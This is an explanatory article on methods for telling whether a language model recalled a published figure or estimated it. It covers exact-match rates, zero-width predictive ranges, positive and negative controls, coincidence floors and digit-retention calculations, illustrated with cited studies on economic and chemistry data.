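# How to tell whether a language model recalled a public fact or reasoned its way to it: exact-match and zero-width-range tests

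## Why an accurate answer does not show how the model got it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numerical settings, the parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, the training data. That text includes encyclopedias, news reports and company accounts, so the model can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. It can also reason its way to an answer. An accurate figure for a well-known company, country, person or substance may therefore come from recall or reasoning, and people who evaluate models often need to find out which.

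A model can produce an accurate answer by recall or by reasoning. Recall means retrieving a value that appeared in its training data. Reasoning, or estimation, means inferring the answer from other knowledge without having retrieved that value. Suppose two models are asked for Apple's revenue in its 2022 financial year, which the company reported as $394.3 billion, and both answer "$394 billion". One retrieves the total, which appeared many times in its training data. The other can't retrieve the total, so it adds up rough figures for the parts: about $206 billion from iPhones, $78 billion from services and $110 billion from everything else. A grader who checks the answers against Apple's accounts marks both correct and can't tell which model recalled the total.

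A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model a release date of September 1, 2026 and a training-data cutoff of June 2026. Cutoffs differ between models of the same family. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so a question about an event in November 2025 may test memory in Opus 4.7 but forecasting in Opus 4.6.

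The published cutoff date can also be the wrong one to use, because only the actual cutoff bears on whether a model could have recalled a fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge the reach of their own knowledge, separates four cutoffs: the one the vendor states, the one the model gives when asked directly, the one implied by which facts it claims to know, and the actual one. It estimates the actual cutoff as the last quarter in which the model's accuracy on dated facts, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance.

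A predictive range is a lower and an upper value between which the model expects the answer to fall, with a stated confidence. For example, a model asked for a 95% range on Apple's revenue might reply "$380 billion to $410 billion". Over many questions, about 95% of such ranges should contain the true value, but models tend to fall short. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) scored ranges on Fermi problems (rough-estimate questions, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago) and found that the share containing the true value often levelled off well below the target even as the stated confidence rose. *QuantSightBench* (2026) uses the same format for numerical forecasts and compares the width of the ranges with the size of the errors, since a useful range should be wider where the estimate is poor.

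The exact-match test measures how often a model's answers equal the published value at a stated precision. Estimates seldom match the published digits exactly, so a match rate well above the coincidence floor (the rate expected from a model that has not recalled the values) suggests recall.

The zero-width-range test measures how often a model, when asked for a predictive range, gives the same value for the lower and upper ends. A model may do this when it has retrieved a figure, because it doesn't have the uncertainty of an estimate to report.

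### Forecasts of a past the model has already seen

Economists face this problem when they test models on history. They tell a model to imagine that it is, say, December 2007, ask it to forecast growth in 2008, and compare the forecast with what happened. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that this exercise cannot show forecasting skill if the training data include the outcome. They prove that skill is "non-identified" in this setting, meaning that the answers a researcher observes are consistent with contradictory accounts of what the model could have forecast.

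The proof starts from the answer the researcher wants, that of a counterfactual model trained only on information available at the date in question. Nobody has this model, so the researcher takes the full model, which was trained on later information too, and adds an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". The instruction changes how the model uses its parameters but not the parameters themselves, and nobody can observe that change from outside.

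Suppose the full model, under this instruction, answers that growth will be below 2.5%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues construct two possible worlds in which the full model has the same parameters, receives the same instruction and gives the same answer. The counterfactual model would have answered "below 2.5%" in one world and "above" in the other. The construction assumes only that, for every possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce it, which is hardly controversial for a large neural network. Since nothing observable differs between the worlds, the researcher cannot tell which one they are in, even by asking again or trying other prompts.

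Correct and wrong forecasts are therefore equally hard to interpret. A forecast may be correct because the instruction worked and the model has skill, or because the instruction failed and the model recalled the outcome. A wrong forecast may be a real forecasting error, or the model may have memorized the outcome but used what it remembers of people's beliefs in 2007 to produce an answer that fits the period.

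This rules out as much as it does because the proof does not restrict how the answer under instruction relates to the counterfactual answer. If the two are unrelated, evidence about one tells us nothing about the other. An evaluator who accepts an extra assumption, or collects another kind of measurement, can conclude somewhat more. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) give a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the stock rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They reason that, because the question contains no news, an answer of "up" or "down" must come from training.

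The best example from Gao and colleagues is Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its stock traded up by roughly 318%. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Gao and colleagues then check whether a model's forecasts from news headlines are more accurate on the days when this query shows strong recall. If they are, memory is contributing to the forecasts. The method shows whether this is true of a whole batch of forecasts, but not what a model with no memory of the event would have answered about Kodak.

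Questions from after the cutoff avoid the difficulty if there are enough of them. When the earlier sample is much larger, the standard error of the difference in accuracy before and after the cutoff is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy after the cutoff and n is the number of questions after it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months of data after the cutoff of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they tested. With one question a month and accuracy near one half, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a 10-point advantage from memory. "Similar accuracy" before and after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the model was not recalling.

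### Evidence of memorisation as a lower bound

Asking for values outright exposes memory better than asking for forecasts, and GPT-4o gave exact values for many economic figures from before its cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues still describe any such finding as a lower bound on what the parameters hold. Retrieving a value shows that the model has stored it, but a model that fails to retrieve a value with one prompt may still do so with different wording or an extra hint.

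In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, meaning without "thinking", the text a model may generate before it commits to an answer. For example, a model may be able to name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. An evaluator who asked only about the band would wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded the fact.

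A match does not prove that the model recalled the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares how often a user can get a model to reproduce text from its training data with how often the model produces similar text it never saw. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings (a token is a word or part of one) from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. The model had not seen the outside endings, so it matched them because they were predictable. Figures can be predictable too, so matches are evidence of memory only to the extent that they exceed the coincidence floor, the rate of matches expected without memory.

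### Kinds of answer between recall and reasoning

Two categories are too few for real answers. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, begin with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model correctly completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored the author's birthplace. It may instead have picked up that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. They separate four prediction scenarios:

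- Generic language modelling: the model continues a text without stating a fact, as when it writes a story.
- Guesswork: it names something of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but without confidence.
- Heuristics recall: it relies on a shortcut set off by a surface feature of the name or the wording.
- Exact fact recall: it has memorised the fact and retrieves it.

Three criteria sort completions into these scenarios: whether the completion is a fact of the right type, whether it is stable, and whether it rests on a shortcut. Saynova and colleagues count a completion as stable if it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt. To detect shortcuts, they look for overlap between the name and the answer, ask the model where the name is common, and replace the person with "She" to see whether the wording alone yields the same answer.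 They use Wikipedia page views to judge whether the model is likely to have memorised the fact. They also invented people to get clear examples of shortcuts. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, confidently predicted that one of them, Serok Nuvrome, was a citizen of Ukraine.

The team then re-examined 1,209 completions from CounterFact, a dataset other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. These completions had been selected only because GPT-2 XL got them right. Of these, 510 probably relied on shortcuts, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised facts about them. Mixing these cases with recall is a problem because recall can dominate an average. When the team traced which parts of the network drive an answer, a sample in which only a third of the items were exact recall produced results similar to those for recall alone. The models in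 this work are small and old, and the team acknowledges that its filters miss some shortcuts, so the proportions should not be applied to current systems, although the categories can be.

On numerical questions, a model may also use approximate recall, in which it retrieves a stored value imprecisely and gives an answer close to the published figure but not equal to it. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) describes a model that correctly recalled Anna Sawai's win at the 76th Emmy Awards but dated the ceremony September 22 instead of September 15.

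The other is inference from recalled facts, as in the sum of Apple's parts. Calderon and colleagues found little of it. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. However, they had deliberately picked facts that nobody could guess. A company's revenue leaves far more room for inference than the name of a club, because a model can work from the company's parts, growth rates and competitors of similar size.

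Applied to Apple's 2022 revenue, the kinds might look like this.

| Kind of answer | What the model does | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Retrieves the reported total | $394.3 billion |
| Approximate recall | Retrieves a blurred version of the total | $390 billion |
| Shortcut | Goes by a cue, such as the usual size of giant technology companies | $300 billion |
| Guess | Produces a dollar figure with little behind it | $120 billion, and something else next time |
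| Inference | Combines other figures it has retrieved | $394 billion |

Most real answers mix these. The inference in the last row begins with recalling the figures for iPhones and services. In the Kodak case, a model can infer from the loan announcement that the good news would lift the stock, but it also has the outcome in memory. Both lead to "up", and the answer does not show how much each contributed.

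Even when a model reasons visibly before answering, it may still have recalled the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, using factual questions that mostly need no intermediate steps. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they could almost never reach with it off, even in 100 attempts. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one question set was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. A larger part came from related facts that the model listed before answering. With reasoning off, the model regained most of the benefit when it was given a short list of these facts, excluding any that disclosed the answer.

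*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge reasoning by its intermediate steps. It defines reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The paper is right that the accuracy of the final answer cannot reveal such a process. But the working before a revenue figure may contain an estimate, or it may only contain reminders that lead the model to recall the figure, and an evaluator has to read it to find out.

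### What recall is worth on new questions

Recall does not carry over to questions nobody has answered yet. Reproducing the boiling point of a common solvent is no evidence that a model can predict the boiling point of a compound no laboratory has made. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations that fail to separate memorisation from generalisation risk overstating what models can safely do in use. For example, in *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past US inflation were comparable to existing benchmarks, but the forecasts they collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale.

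Stored knowledge is still useful to a forecaster. Bhaskara and colleagues tested four leading models on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. Models that better recalled the ten most similar past events gave forecasts closer to the market price on questions still open. Confident but wrong recall of similar events was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast, stronger than having no memory of them. These are correlations, and richer training data on a topic could improve both recall and forecasts.

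The loss of accuracy after the cutoff does not always show in an average, either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) measured forecasts by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For every Claude model tested, the scores before and after the cutoff were within 0.03 of each other. But when the events were sorted by trading volume, a stand-in for prominence, prominent events were harder for these models than obscure ones after the cutoff, though no harder before it. This suggests that memory mattered more than the averages alone would indicate.

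## Choosing the questions, the controls and the prompt

Both tests are more reliable when a model is less likely to give the same answer without recalling it, and that depends largely on the questions. The US unemployment rate is a poor choice because it moves slowly and the government publishes it to one decimal place. A model that can estimate it within 0.3 points has about one chance in seven of hitting the exact figure. Apple's 2022 revenue is a better choice because an estimate within 5% of $394.3 billion could be any of nearly 400 values at one decimal place.

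### Questions with one exact answer

A figure with many digits can still be easy to guess if it barely changes. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* offers four candidate values for each numerical fact, and on 47% of these facts a model could choose correctly by picking the candidate closest to last month's value. The benchmark excludes those facts when it measures knowledge. Multiple choice has two further drawbacks for an exact-match test, which open questions avoid: a random guess is right one time in four, and the model can recognise the published value among the options.

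The evaluator also has to decide which published value counts, because statistical agencies revise their figures. A model that recalls the first GDP release will fail an exact match against today's database. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counted revisions using ALFRED, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archive that keeps every version of a series. Statisticians had revised each US payroll figure 12.9 times on average, each GDP figure 10.3 times, each consumer price inflation figure 5.0 times and each unemployment figure 1.9 times. Most of the inflation revisions were very small.

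The remedy is to name the version in the question and score the answer against that version. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the "earliest estimate" of GDP growth, inflation, housing starts and payrolls, and compared the answers with the values first published. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, wrote one prompt for the first release and another for the fully revised figure, but the GDP answers they got from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were a mixture of the two whichever they asked for. Checking answers against both versions can therefore help. This gives an estimate two chances to match by luck, so the controls should also be checked against both.

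Stock splits can leave a past share price with two recorded values. After a four-for-one split, many databases divide all earlier prices by four, so a share that closed at $400 on the day now appears as $100. A model that learned the price from that day's news would answer $400. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reverses these adjustments to recover the prices people saw at the time. Company accounts can be ambiguous too. Apple's financial year ends in September, so a question about "2022" has two defensible answers unless it specifies the financial or calendar year.

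The questions should cover both famous and obscure entities, because models recall popular facts more often and the match rate for household names is a poor guide to the rate for others. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested seven giant technology companies and random samples of stocks from different size groups, more than 4,200 ticker symbols in all. The questions should also cover a range of dates. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* samples dates sparsely before 2021 and densely afterwards, because the cutoffs of current models fall in the later period.

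### Positive controls

A positive control is a set of questions whose answers the model has almost certainly memorised. The best candidates are values that appear in many textbooks and tables, such as atomic weights and the boiling points of common solvents. If the model's answers don't match these values, something is wrong with the test.

The fault is often in how the answer is extracted or how units are read. Crane and colleagues used a second model to extract the final figure from each long response, but their program sometimes missed it because the second model capitalised the word "Answer" inconsistently. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) dropped Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from *OPENESTIMATE*, a benchmark of numerical estimation, because it misread units and its errors were orders of magnitude larger than other models'. In an exact-match test, either fault would look like a failure to recall.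 Positive controls expose such faults if they go through the same prompt and scoring code as the real questions.

Constants that the model must have memorised also serve as controls for the range test. If the model gives a wide range for one of them, the prompt's wording is discouraging zero-width ranges, so their absence on other questions is little evidence that the model reasoned its way to those answers.

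### Negative controls

A negative control is a set of questions whose answers the model cannot have seen in training. It directly measures how often the model's answers are correct by coincidence. The three ways to build one leave the model with different amounts of information to reason from.

The simplest control is to ask about values published after the knowledge cutoff, keeping the same companies and the same kind of figure and changing only the date. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks for economic indicators before their official release, so that no training data could contain them. For figures that are already public, the control depends on an accurate cutoff date, which an evaluator may have to find by testing. The control also stops working with the next model, which will have trained on the answers.

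Controls like these can show that the score expected from random guessing is too low a baseline. On the benchmark in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, random guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 responded that it did not know any of the 231 facts dated after its measured knowledge cutoff, yet it chose the correct value for 33% of them. Some of the difference may be luck, but a model can also pick the right option by extending a trend, and the benchmark's screening removes only the crudest form of this.

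The second way is to invent the entity. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, used invented people, projects and papers to calibrate NameRank, a score for how widely language models recognise a name. They asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 real entities. Each question gave the name and a short description, and invited the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity. Another model judged the responses, giving credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that earned credit.

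Li and Shi put the invented entities through the same process. They checked that a web search for each name found nothing, and wrote descriptions and reference answers to the same pattern as the real ones. Any score above zero on these entities came from guessing. The average was 0.01 across 41 invented people and artifacts, and 0.06 across four invented papers, whose descriptive titles revealed some of their contents. The score for gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 0.12, which is low but clearly above the guessing floor for people. The score for medallists at China's national mathematics olympiad was 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

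The figure for papers is rough because it comes from only 144 responses, but it illustrates why a negative control should resemble the questions it is meant to calibrate. A floor measured on bare names would be too low for questions that include hints.

An invented company has no published revenue to match, so for a numerical exact-match test the evaluator can assign it one, drawn from the revenues of real companies of the same description, and count how often the model gives that figure. The resulting floor will probably also be too low, because the model can use other facts about Apple to estimate Apple's revenue but has no facts about a company that doesn't exist. The zero-width-range test works on invented companies without any changes. If a model gives "$4.2 billion to $4.2 billion" for one of them, it cannot be recalling the company's revenue.

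The third way is to ask for real statistics that nobody has published. Renda and colleagues generate these from three large datasets: job listings from Glassdoor, company funding records from PitchBook, and NHANES, a US health survey. Their procedure randomly chooses up to three attributes, keeps only the rows that match, and takes the mean of the quantity of interest. It discards the result if too few rows remain or if the mean is too close to that of the whole dataset. Each condition has to shift the mean by at least 5%, so a model can't do well by giving the overall average.

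One resulting question is what US adults weigh on average if they have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. Probably nobody has published this average, but a model that has learned how weight varies with diabetes can still estimate it. The control therefore shows what answers look like when a model has relevant knowledge but no stored value. Renda and colleagues found that the models' estimates were about as useful as five samples from the underlying data.

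Not all 178 statistics in the benchmark suit this purpose. Nineteen apply no conditions, and some of those, such as the average weight of American adults, are widely reported. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage may remain in the rest. A cautious evaluator could keep only the 106 statistics with two or three conditions, because a statistic with a single condition ("adults with diabetes") is the kind of figure a health agency publishes. The evaluator should also round the answers to as many digits as the real questions have, or the two match rates won't be comparable.

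### "Give the published value" and "estimate this"

An evaluator needs to ask each question both as a request for a fact ("What revenue did Apple report for its 2022 financial year?") and as a request for a judgement ("Estimate Apple's revenue for its 2022 financial year."). The factual wording makes recall most likely, so the evaluator can use it to find out what the model can retrieve. The estimate wording is closer to the task the evaluator usually cares about, and tests whether the model gives retrieved values there too.

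Models often recall a value even when the prompt asks them to predict it. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 chose correctly on 76% of the facts that count towards knowledge, both when the prompt simply asked for the values and when it asked the model to "predict" them. With the "predict" prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 50% to 43% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 54% to 44%. The answer options also differed between the two versions, so the word "predict" may not account for all of the drop.

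If exact matches appear when the prompt asks for the published value and vanish when it asks for an estimate, the model may have estimated in the second case, or it may have retrieved the figure and rounded it because estimates are expected to be round. Asking for the published value also implies that one exists, which may lead a model that has not memorized a value to produce a precise-looking figure. The negative controls should therefore be run with both prompts.

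Letting the model answer "unknown" to keep out guesses also discards recalled answers. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as its best guess. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. It is better to have the model state whether it knows the value and give a best guess either way, as this benchmark does. Crane and colleagues' early prompts produced many ranges and many failures to answer, until they told the model to always give a single number.

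The question should contain no neighbouring values. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for daily closing levels of the S&P 500 share index after the model's cutoff, and its answers were off by 16.9% on average. When they supplied the previous two days' levels, the error fell to 0.6%, about the same as the model achieved from memory alone on dates before the cutoff. The model had no memory of the later dates, but it could estimate each level from the previous two because the index doesn't move much in a day.

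### Asking for the range

The model can give a range in the same reply as the answer or in a separate call, meaning a fresh request. Using the same reply is cheaper, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues collected their 0–100 confidence scores that way. But a model that has just written "$394.3 billion" has that figure in its context when it writes the range, so the range may shrink to that single figure whether or not the model recalled it from memory.

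*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence in an answer depends on how the prompt asks for it, even when the answer stays the same. The effect persisted with a 0–100 scale and in larger models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) collects its numerical ratings in a separate call after the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers from ratings further, using maths problems. One prompt asks only for a solution, another asks only how confident the model is that it could find one, and a third asks for both.

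Renda and colleagues, by contrast, found that asking for estimates as the parameters of a distribution, as percentiles, or as a mean with a standard deviation made no important difference to accuracy or calibration. But their questions had no stored answer, and averages over many ranges can hide a change in how often the two ends coincide. For the zero-width-range test, the safer main design is a fresh call that asks only for the range. A second run that asks for the answer and the range together will show how much the order matters.

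The prompt's wording can widen or narrow the ranges a model gives. A prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks for 90% ranges and explains that ranges that are too narrow will contain the answer less than 90% of the time. That is sound advice for calibration, but it might lead a model to widen a range that would otherwise have had zero width. Adding "the two ends may be equal if you know the exact value" makes clear that a zero-width range is allowed, but also suggests giving one. Since neither version is neutral, the evaluator should pick one and use it for every control. The same prompt also puts several questions into one call, but asking one question per call is better because an early range can set the pattern for later ones.

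A fixed confidence level, such as 95%, makes results comparable across questions, but it is not a measured probability. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, the 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

### Repeats, versions and reasoning effort

Each question needs several calls, because a model's answers can vary from one call to the next. The usual precaution is to set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers still varied at that setting. Only 42% of pairs of responses to an identical prompt shared their first 50 characters, and the GDP estimates varied almost as much as they did at the default temperature. For their main results, Crane and colleagues ran each query ten times and averaged the estimates.

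An exact-match test should score every answer separately and report the share that match. Averaging the answers suits a study of errors, but it can hide exact matches. Five answers of $394.3 billion and five of $390 billion average to $392.15 billion, which the model never gave and which matches nothing. If the evaluator needs a single figure per question, the median of an odd number of answers is always one the model gave. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) takes the median of three answers when it checks whether the model gpt-6-luna recalls a consumer confidence index. It counts anything within one point of the official value as recalled, so approximate recall and good estimates also pass.

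A model's name alone does not identify the exact version an evaluator tested. Anthropic released a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the same name as the June version, so Crane and colleagues give the full identifier of the one they used. Lopez-Lira and colleagues chose a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that OpenAI would not update. An intermediary service can make it harder to confirm which model is being tested. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* accessed its largest models through one and excluded a model whose identity it could not verify.

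Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before answering, also needs to be held constant. It had little effect on answers about the unpublished statistics used by Renda and colleagues, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it can determine whether a model recalls a published value. A researcher who compares one model at high effort with another at low effort could mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in what the models had memorised.

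### Why web search must be off

A model that looks up a figure will match it exactly and give a range of zero width, but neither result is evidence about its training. Tool access also undermines the negative controls, because the model could find a figure released after the cutoff, and an agent that can run code could download the NHANES data and compute the "unpublished" averages itself. Where possible, the evaluator should disable search and other tools in the settings instead of only telling the model not to use them.

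Forecasting researchers have tried to allow search but limit it to pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well these date filters work. They searched Google for 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, setting the date limit to the day each question opened. A language model then rated the roughly 100 pages returned per question from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (gave the answer away).

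For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, these figures were higher, at 81% and 55%. To check the model's ratings, two people rated 134 of the pages. They agreed exactly with the model on 76%, counting the two lowest ratings as one. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

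Some pages leaked later information because their owners had kept updating them. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date would not have caught the leak. A page can also leak an answer through what it omits. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and lists no war answers the question of whether there would be a war by 2024.

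El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts by testing OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's cutoff. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With the pages rated 3 or 4, the score improved to 0.108. They picked these questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average gain across their full set of questions would be smaller.

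## Running the exact-match test

The exact-match rate is the share of scored answers that equal the published value at a stated precision. If an evaluator asks 200 questions once each and 61 answers match the published figures to three significant digits, the rate is 61/200, or 30.5%.

Before scoring, the evaluator has to choose whether to round answers to three significant digits or truncate them. An answer of 436.8 matches a published 437 if rounded, but not if truncated. Either rule works if the evaluator also applies it to the controls. The evaluator should also exclude published values with fewer than three significant digits, such as 0.9, because many matches to them would be luck.

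### The coincidence floor

To interpret a match rate of 30.5%, the evaluator needs to know how often the answers would match without recall. Suppose the published value is 437 and a model's estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on that value. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 5%, that is about 22 units. The model matches all three digits when its estimate falls between 436.5 and 437.5, a window one unit wide at the top of the curve. The chance of that is about 0.4 × 1/22, or 2%, where 0.4 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. With a standard deviation of 1%, the chance rises to about 9%.

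A match rate of 9% could come from a model that recalls one value in eleven and estimates the rest poorly, or from one that recalls none but estimates very well.

For other values the floor is roughly 0.4 × u/s, where u is the gap between neighbouring values at the chosen precision and s is the standard deviation of the errors, in the same units. This approximation works when s is larger than u. At three digits and 5% error, the floor is about 8% for a value of 101 but under 1% for 987, because one unit is a much bigger fraction of 101. A fourth digit cuts the floor about tenfold. An estimator with a 5% error would match all four digits of Apple's $394.3 billion about once in 500 tries.

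The formula requires the typical error of the answers that the model did not recall, but nobody can observe those answers separately. The answers that miss give a rough estimate of that error. But real errors seldom follow a bell curve, so a well-matched negative control is a better guide.

Researchers used the same reasoning on whole tables before they applied it to single figures. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reproduce parts of well-known data files, such as the Titanic passenger list, word for word. The models had to supply the next rows at the start of the file, the next row at a random point, a single highly distinctive value missing from a row, or only the first token of the next row. The first-token test had an explicit coincidence floor, which was the accuracy of always giving the most common token. Both models could continue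 the opening rows of all six files that were public before 2021, and on four of them the other tests also gave evidence of memorisation. Neither model showed such memory of five newer or private files. Bordt and colleagues regard success on these tests as definitive evidence of memorisation but failure as weak evidence against it.

### Digit retention

The match rate reflects both how often the model gets the size of a number roughly right and how often it also gets the fine detail. Digit retention measures only the detail. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the number of answers that match the published value to at least one, two and three digits, respectively. The retention figures are m₂/m₁ and m₃/m₂.

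A model that recalls a value has all of its digits, so retention should be close to 100%. A model that estimates the value may well get the first digit right, but if its error is large compared with the next digit's place value, that digit will be nearly random and retention should be about 10%.

Take an invented test with 200 answers, of which 116 match to one digit, 66 to two and 61 to three. Retention is 66/116, or 57%, at the first step and 61/66, or 92%, at the second. Neither looks like pure recall or pure estimation. Suppose the model recalled R of the 116 and estimated the rest, and that an estimate's next digit matches one time in ten. The two-digit matches then consist of all R recalled answers and a tenth of the others:

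66 = R + 0.1 × (116 − R)

This gives R ≈ 60. The second step, 61 = R + 0.1 × (66 − R), gives the same result. A pure estimator that started with the same 116 one-digit matches would have had about 12 at two digits and 1 at three.

In general, if f is the retention expected without recall, R = (mₖ₊₁ − f × mₖ)/(1 − f). Calculating R at both steps tests f, because if the results disagree, f is wrong for at least one step. The later step is less sensitive to f because so few unrecalled answers are left by then. If the true value of f in this example were 20%, the first step would give about 54 recalled answers, but the second would still give about 60.

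### Nine models on three old chemistry datasets

Busch, Tacke and colleagues applied both measures to chemistry in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, first released in March 2026. They tested three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on three datasets that had been on the internet for years: the Delaney dataset of how well compounds dissolve in water, a set of lipophilicity values (how a compound divides between oil and water), and QM7, which lists the computed energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. They gave the models each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its structure, such as c1ccccc1 for benzene.

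The team made recall as easy as possible in the prompt. They told the model that it was an expert chemist who knew the dataset very well, named the dataset again in the question, and asked for only a number. They asked each question five times and scored only published values with at least three significant digits.

The negative control was a set of antiviral potencies released in 2025, after the models' cutoffs. The positive controls were the atomic weights of 41 elements and the boiling points of 45 compounds from Wikipedia. The table pools results from the nine models.

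| Questions | Three-digit match rate | m₂/m₁ | m₃/m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney solubility | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| QM7 energies | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency (negative control) | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Atomic weights (positive control) | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points (positive control) | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |

The old datasets behaved like the data the models could not have seen, and nothing like the values they had memorised. For individual models, match rates ran from 91.7% to 100% on atomic weights and from 6.8% to 75.1% on boiling points. (A summary table in the same paper gives somewhat different ranges, 95–100% and 16–78%.)

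GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, had the lowest boiling-point score, matching only 6.8% of the values to three digits. Its retention was 63% at the first step and 54% at the second, so it had apparently recalled a few boiling points exactly and estimated the rest badly. Without the retention figures, an evaluator might attribute the matches to good estimation.

For solubility, by contrast, the models' answers on the Delaney molecules followed the true values closely, with a median correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but their later digits matched the published ones no more often than chance. The models had learned how structure affects solubility but did not retrieve the published numbers. Busch and colleagues say that the models were most likely not trained on these particular tables, but that only access to the training data could prove it, and that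 a test of exact digits cannot exclude approximate recall.

The positive controls are important to this result. An earlier version of the paper had no positive controls and reported no three-digit match for Delaney in 18,000 answers. At the revised version's rate, it should have found more than 50, so the prompt or the scoring presumably changed between versions.

The form of answer a prompt asks for can also hide recall. In their main experiments, Busch and colleagues prompted the models to find similar molecules and report a weighted average of their values. A model that follows this instruction can't report a recalled number, even if it could have recalled one. When the team tried such a prompt on the positive controls, the models still produced exact values, but much less often.

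### When 10% is the wrong floor

QM7 stands out in the table, with 17.8% retention at the first step. The ten-ticket lottery assumes that all ten digits are equally common, and in QM7 they are not. Most of its values lie between −500 and −2,500, and their second digits cluster. The evaluator can correct for this by working out how often two different published values share a digit:

floor = Σ n_d(n_d − 1) / (n(n − 1))

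Here n is the number of published values, n_d is the number with digit d in the position being tested, and the sum runs over the ten digits. For QM7's second digit the floor is 13.1%. Summing the squared share of each digit is simpler but gives too high a floor in small sets. For the 45 boiling points it gives 12.5%, compared with 10.5% from the formula above.

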